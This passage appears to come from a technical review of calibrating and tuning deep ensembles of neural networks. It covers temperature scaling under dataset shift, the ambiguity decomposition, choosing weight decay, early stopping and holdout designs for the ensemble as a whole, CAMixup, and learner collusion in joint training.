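| Ensemble, pool-then-calibrate | 64.6% | 1.7% | 1.059 |

The correction worked because this ensemble started out very under-confident and the noise was mild. The noise lowered its accuracy by 6 points, but its ECE stayed close to the 13.9% it had on clean images. Its confidence had apparently fallen by about as much as its accuracy, so it still needed almost the same correction.

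They also report that the correction made unfamiliar images easier to recognize as unfamiliar. The gap in median entropy between CIFAR-10 images and images of other kinds of objects grew from 0.36 to 0.52. But a lower temperature changes the scale of the entropies and mostly keeps their order, so a wider gap does not show that the ensemble separates the two groups better.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They studied eight tasks in which the test images differed from the training images in realistic ways, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain, or wildlife photographs from new locations. They averaged the predictions of random groups of three classifiers, drawn from a pool with various designs.

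The ensembles were better calibrated on changed images than single models were, whichever correction they used. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on the changed images than fitting one after averaging, but the reverse was true on familiar images in five of the eight tasks.

A likely reason is that the under-confidence left by calibrate-then-pool offsets some of the over-confidence that a change of data usually brings. But nothing adjusts this under-confidence to the size of the change. The members also had different designs, so putting their confidence on a common scale may have helped for the reason Kumar and colleagues gave.

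Calibration can also lower confidence too much. For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best calibration on changed images by adding unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to fit the temperature. For ensembles, the same step often made calibration worse, on changed images and even more on familiar ones, probably because averaging had already lowered confidence by much of the amount needed.

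JUCAL's second constant might make a correction more robust, but Heiss and colleagues showed this only on small artificial examples. Their tests on text used validation and test data of the same kind, and they acknowledge that JUCAL offers no guarantees under extreme changes. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that corrections after training improve calibration on familiar data but do not by themselves make a model robust on unfamiliar data.

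### When sharpening becomes risky

A rough calculation shows when raising an ensemble's confidence does more harm than good. Let g be the amount by which its accuracy exceeds its average confidence on familiar data, and suppose that the correction raises confidence by g on any data. If accuracy then falls by Δ more than the uncorrected confidence does, the gap between accuracy and confidence is g − Δ without the correction and −Δ with it. The corrected ensemble is further from calibration if

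$$\Delta > \frac{g}{2}$$

Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble was under-confident by about 14 points (g), so accuracy could have fallen by up to 7 points more than confidence before the correction did harm. Boulila and colleagues' mixed group of three text classifiers was under-confident by only about 0.6 points, so the correction would have done harm if accuracy had fallen just over 0.3 points more than confidence. When they switched to posts from another collection, their ensembles' accuracy fell relative to confidence by far more than that.

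## Tuning the training for the ensemble as a whole

Temperatures and covariance factors correct networks after training. But training choices, such as how long to train, also affect how confident the members are and how much they disagree. People usually make these choices by testing one network at a time, and the best settings for one network may not be best for an average of several.

### What tuning one model leaves out

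Suppose M members predict the values $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for an outcome y, and let $\bar f$ be their mean. Each member's error has two parts:

$$f_m - y = (f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members leaves no cross term, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging the result gives the identity used earlier for Gaussian predictions:

$$\underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{ensemble loss}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-y)^2}_{\text{average member loss}} - \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

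In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) called the last term the ambiguity of the ensemble. It is never negative, and someone who tunes each member separately never measures it.

For example, suppose the outcome is 10, and we compare two training settings, using each to train two networks. The settings differ in regularization, meaning any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

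| Regularization | Predictions | Average member loss | Disagreement | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 and 13 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak | 8 and 13 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

The strongly regularized networks are better individually, but the weakly regularized ones make a far better ensemble because their errors have opposite signs and largely cancel. A new setting helps the ensemble only if it raises disagreement by more than it raises the average member loss. For example, predictions of 13 and 17 disagree more than 11 and 13 do, but their ensemble loss is higher, at 25.

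The same split works for any convex loss, but the disagreement term takes a different form. For NLL with averaged probabilities, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, give it as

$$\frac1M\sum_m \log\frac{\bar p_y}{p^{(m)}_y}$$

where y is the correct class. If two members give the correct class 0.9 and 0.4, their average NLL is 0.511 and the ensemble's is 0.431, so the disagreement term is 0.080. If there are only two classes and the other one is correct, the members gave it 0.1 and 0.6, and the term is 0.357. So for NLL one needs to know the right answers to measure it, while for squared error unlabelled examples are enough.

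### Overfitting that averaging repairs

*Learning with ensembles* (Sollich and Krogh, 1995) showed that an ensemble may perform best when its members overfit. The paper studied linear networks with weight decay, a form of regularization that adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. This model can be solved exactly.

When there are as many training examples as weights and the noise has a variance of 0.2, the best λ for a single network is 0.2. Their formulas give this network an expected squared error of 0.36, not counting the noise in the outcome itself. With λ = 0.05, the network overfits and its error is 0.47. If a very large number of these overfitting networks are each trained on their own random 73% of the examples, each network's error rises to 0.55, but the error of their average prediction falls to 0.36.

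In this case the ensemble only matches the best single network. It can do clearly better when training is random, so that networks trained on the same data end up with different weights, as real neural networks do. Networks with too much regularization gained nothing from training on different subsets.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested how much this matters for modern networks, using the same four datasets and ensemble sizes as in their temperature experiments. For each dataset they tried a range of weight decays and chose one by the average NLL of single networks and another by the NLL of the ensemble. The table shows how the ensemble did on test data with each choice:

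| Data | Weight decay, single → ensemble | Error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00075 → 0.00056 | 4.09% → 4.12% | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Graphs | 0.0032 → 0.0027 | 19.2% → 18.5% | 0.443 → 0.435 | 3.4% → 3.4% |
| Forest types | 0.000056 → 0.000018 | 3.31% → 3.16% | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| News | 0.000056, unchanged | 7.55% | 0.232 | 2.0% |

The ensemble did best with less weight decay on three datasets, consistent with the theory, but the NLL improved only slightly on each. The ECE improved on CIFAR-10, stayed the same on the graph data and got worse on the forest-type data.

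For the graph networks, the lighter weight decay raised the members' average NLL from 0.480 to 0.485, but it raised the disagreement term by more, from 0.037 to 0.050, so the ensemble's NLL fell. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement term hardly changed, and the ensemble's NLL improved slightly because its members were slightly better.

Averaging can correct only some of the overfitting. Without weight decay, the news classifiers had an average NLL of 1.085 and their ensemble had 0.328, still much worse than the 0.232 in the table. The ensemble did as well without weight decay as with it only on the forest types (0.082).

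Choosing the weight decay this way takes a lot of compute, because every candidate value requires training a whole ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest finding the best value for one network and then also trying slightly lower ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) similarly reports that, for language models, the members of a very large ensemble did best with more passes through the data and less weight decay than a single model.

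### When to stop training

Early stopping is another form of regularization, and tuning it jointly adds almost no work. Training ends when the NLL on validation data, measured after each epoch (one pass through the training data), stops improving. Usually each member stops at its own best point. With joint early stopping, all members train side by side and stop together when the NLL of their averaged prediction stops improving. Fredsgaard and Schmidt waited for ten epochs without improvement in both individual and joint early stopping.

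Joint stopping gave the ensemble lower error and NLL on all four datasets. The ensemble's ECE improved on three of them and stayed about the same on the graph dataset. Training lasted longer, and the individual members became more accurate, but their NLL and calibration generally got worse.

The likely reason is that a network can become overconfident while its accuracy is still rising. Its own NLL then starts to rise, so individual stopping ends its training. Averaging removes some of this overconfidence, so the ensemble's NLL keeps falling for longer. Greater disagreement among the networks does not explain the gain, since disagreement rose on the news articles, fell on the forest types and barely changed on the other two datasets.

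Like a shared temperature, joint stopping leaves the members over-confident but brings the ensemble closer to calibration. This may be why adding a shared temperature afterwards did not help significantly or consistently. The ensemble's NLL rose from 0.473 to 0.476 on the graphs, fell from 0.241 to 0.239 on the news articles, and did not change on the forest types. The largest improvement was on CIFAR-10, where NLL fell from 0.223 to 0.213, a little under two standard errors over five runs.

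But the jointly stopped CIFAR-10 ensemble misclassified 6.8% of the test images, compared with 4.1% for the ensemble in the weight decay experiment. Its networks were trained without weight decay and with a different optimizer. Joint stopping may make a temperature unnecessary, but it does not replace other regularization.

### Validation data for a whole ensemble

To score an ensemble fairly, one needs examples that none of its members trained on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compare three ways of setting examples aside. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled examples and four members, and each member holds out 100 examples and trains on the other 900:

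| Holdout | How members share it | Examples that no member trains on | What one can score on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All hold out the same 100 | 100 | The whole ensemble, on 100 |
| Disjoint | Each holds out a different 100 | 0 | Each member alone, on 100 |
| Overlapping | Each shares 50 with one neighbor and 50 with another | 0 | Four pairs of neighbors, on 50 each |

The overlapping design, their own proposal, arranges the members in a ring so that each shares holdout data with its two neighbours. Member 2, for example, shares half of its holdout with member 1 and half with member 3. One can then choose a stopping point or a temperature by the average performance of the neighbouring pairs.

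A pair has two thirds of the disagreement of four members and 57% of that of eight, according to the factor 1 − 1/M from the two-signal example, so a correction fitted to pairs should be too weak for the whole ensemble. The temperature experiments are consistent with this. With 5% of the data held out, temperatures fitted to pairs left an ECE of 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on the news articles, compared with 0.5% and 2.1% for temperatures fitted to the whole ensemble.

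Sollich and Krogh point out that an ensemble's squared error can still be estimated when its members have disjoint holdouts, by averaging the members' errors on their own holdouts and subtracting their disagreement on unlabelled data. This does not work for the NLL of averaged probabilities, where the disagreement term depends on the correct class and so needs labels. In the early stopping experiments, disjoint holdouts consistently gave the worst ensembles.

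A large shared holdout raises the ensemble's error because no member trains on that data. On CIFAR-10, the unscaled ensemble's error rose from 4.1% to 4.7% when the shared holdout grew from 1% to 20% of the data. The effect was larger on the graph dataset, which is small. When half the graphs were held out, the ensemble's error was 20.8% with a shared holdout and 18.9% with overlapping holdouts. Individual members had similar errors in both designs (21.7% and 21.2%), so most of the difference came from the members training on different graphs.

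Fredsgaard and Schmidt nevertheless recommend a shared holdout in most cases, and they found that holding out 1% to 5% of the data was usually best for tuning temperatures. They see overlapping holdouts as an option when data are so scarce that a usable validation set would take up a large share of the data.

### Leakage between members that share weights

Separate holdouts assume that the members are separate networks. To save memory and computation, some ensembles share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, each layer has one common weight matrix W, and member m multiplies it entry by entry by a matrix built from two short vectors of its own:

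$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^\top)$$

If member 1 holds out an example that member 2 trains on, the example changes the shared weights W. This leaks information about member 1's holdout set into its weights and makes its validation score too good.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt looked for such leakage in BatchEnsembles of four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 2% of the data held out for each member. How much they found depended on the starting values of the short vectors. The table compares random values around 1 (with a standard deviation of 0.5) with values of +1 or −1 chosen at random:

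| Starting values | Holdout | Epochs | Error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 | Shared | 14 | 10.2% | 0.363 | 4.1% |
| Around 1 | Overlapping | 58 | 7.8% | 0.430 | 5.0% |
| +1 or −1 | Shared | 40 | 7.9% | 0.258 | 2.0% |
| +1 or −1 | Overlapping | 37 | 8.1% | 0.259 | 2.2% |
| Four separate networks | Shared | 45 | 6.7% | 0.221 | 1.4% |

With starting values around 1 and overlapping holdouts, the validation scores stayed close to the training scores and far from the test scores, a clear sign of leakage. Training therefore ran about four times as long as with a shared holdout. The error fell, but the NLL and the ECE rose, and the predictions became much more certain. When the starting values had random signs, the members disagreed about as much as separate networks do, and the choice of holdout made little difference. A shared holdout avoids leakage because no member trains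 on it.

### Mixup that depends on the class

Mixup, which trains networks on blended images and labels, is another choice that can suit a single network but harm an ensemble. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found this independently of Rahaman and Thiery in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They tested deep ensembles, BatchEnsembles and MC-dropout with Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated.

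Mixup lowers each member's confidence, and averaging the members' predictions lowers it further. Wen and colleagues checked that mixup's blended labels were responsible. Label smoothing, which also softens the labels, harmed the ensembles' calibration too, especially when the smoothing was strong. AugMix, which distorts the images but leaves the labels unchanged, did not make the ensembles under-confident.

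Their remedy, CAMixup, switches mixup on and off for each class during training. After every epoch, it compares accuracy with average confidence for each class on validation images (2,500 for CIFAR). If accuracy is higher, the model is under-confident about that class, so CAMixup turns mixup off for the class in the next epoch. Otherwise, it turns mixup on. In a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, cars and ships got mixup in fewer than 10% of the 250 epochs, while cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart, got it in more than 80%.

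| | BatchEnsemble: accuracy | ECE | Deep ensemble: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no mixup | 96.2% | 1.8% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 97.0% | 6.4% | 97.1% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CAMixup | 96.9% | 1.2% | 97.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, no mixup | 81.9% | 2.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 83.1% | 9.7% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100, CAMixup | 83.0% | 2.3% | 83.7% | 5.2% |

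For BatchEnsembles, CAMixup kept nearly all of mixup's gain in accuracy and gave a lower ECE than training without mixup. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, CAMixup lowered a BatchEnsemble's ECE from 2.1% with mixup to 1.5%, while accuracy fell by 0.1 points. It also kept most of mixup's benefit on corrupted images, where models tend to be over-confident, so lower confidence helps. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the BatchEnsemble's ECE was 12.9% without mixup, 9.3% with mixup and 9.7% with CAMixup.

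Deep ensembles were still clearly under-confident after the change, and were better calibrated without mixup. Wen and colleagues suggest that deep ensembles with mixup are harder to correct because their calibration is worse to start with, but deep ensembles and BatchEnsembles had almost the same ECE with plain mixup. Disagreement among members could also explain the difference. CAMixup seems to follow each member's own confidence, since Wen and colleagues count the epochs with mixup separately for each member. It would then produce members that are close to calibrated, and their average is under-confident to the extent that they disagree. Wen and colleagues initialized their BatchEnsembles with vectors around 1, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured far less disagreement in BatchEnsembles of that kind than among separate networks.

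A temperature fitted to the ensemble can correct the remaining miscalibration. Wen and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE further on ordinary test images, but not on corrupted ones.

### Training all members on one loss

Joint training trains the members directly on the ensemble's loss, which is the loss of their averaged prediction. It treats them as parts of one large network and adjusts all their weights together to lower that loss. In the experiments on weight decay and early stopping, by contrast, each network minimized its own loss, and only the choice of setting depended on the ensemble.

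Training an ensemble's networks jointly makes it less accurate than training them independently. Jeffares and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet for eight network designs, in ensembles of three to ten networks, and joint training lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points in every comparison. For example, the accuracy of an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks was 68.1% with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

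The decomposition of the loss helps to explain this. Jeffares and colleagues use a training loss that lies between the two methods:

$$\text{average member loss} - \beta \times \text{disagreement}$$

The training loss is the average member loss minus β times the disagreement, so β = 0 gives independent training and β = 1 gives joint training. Suppose two members both predict 10. If one moves to 15 and the other to 5, their average stays at 10, but the average member loss and the disagreement both rise by 25. The training loss therefore changes by 25(1 − β), which is 25 under independent training and zero under joint training. With β above 1, the members could lower the loss without limit by moving further apart.

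Jeffares and colleagues call such offsetting shifts "learner collusion". The shifts cancel on the training examples, but nothing ensures that they also cancel on new ones. In tests on four regression datasets, disagreement rose steeply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each member's constant bias, which does not change the average, typically removed about half of this disagreement. The members also came to depend on one another, so leaving a few out at random raised the error sharply. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles had a much larger gap between training loss and test loss.

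Choosing a weight decay or a stopping point by the ensemble's performance on held-out examples avoids this failure, because members that train independently cannot adjust to one another's errors, and their disagreement lowers the held-out loss only if it generalizes. Values of β below 1 may still be useful, since most of the damage appeared only close to 1, but Jeffares and colleagues concluded that independent training is generally the better choice.
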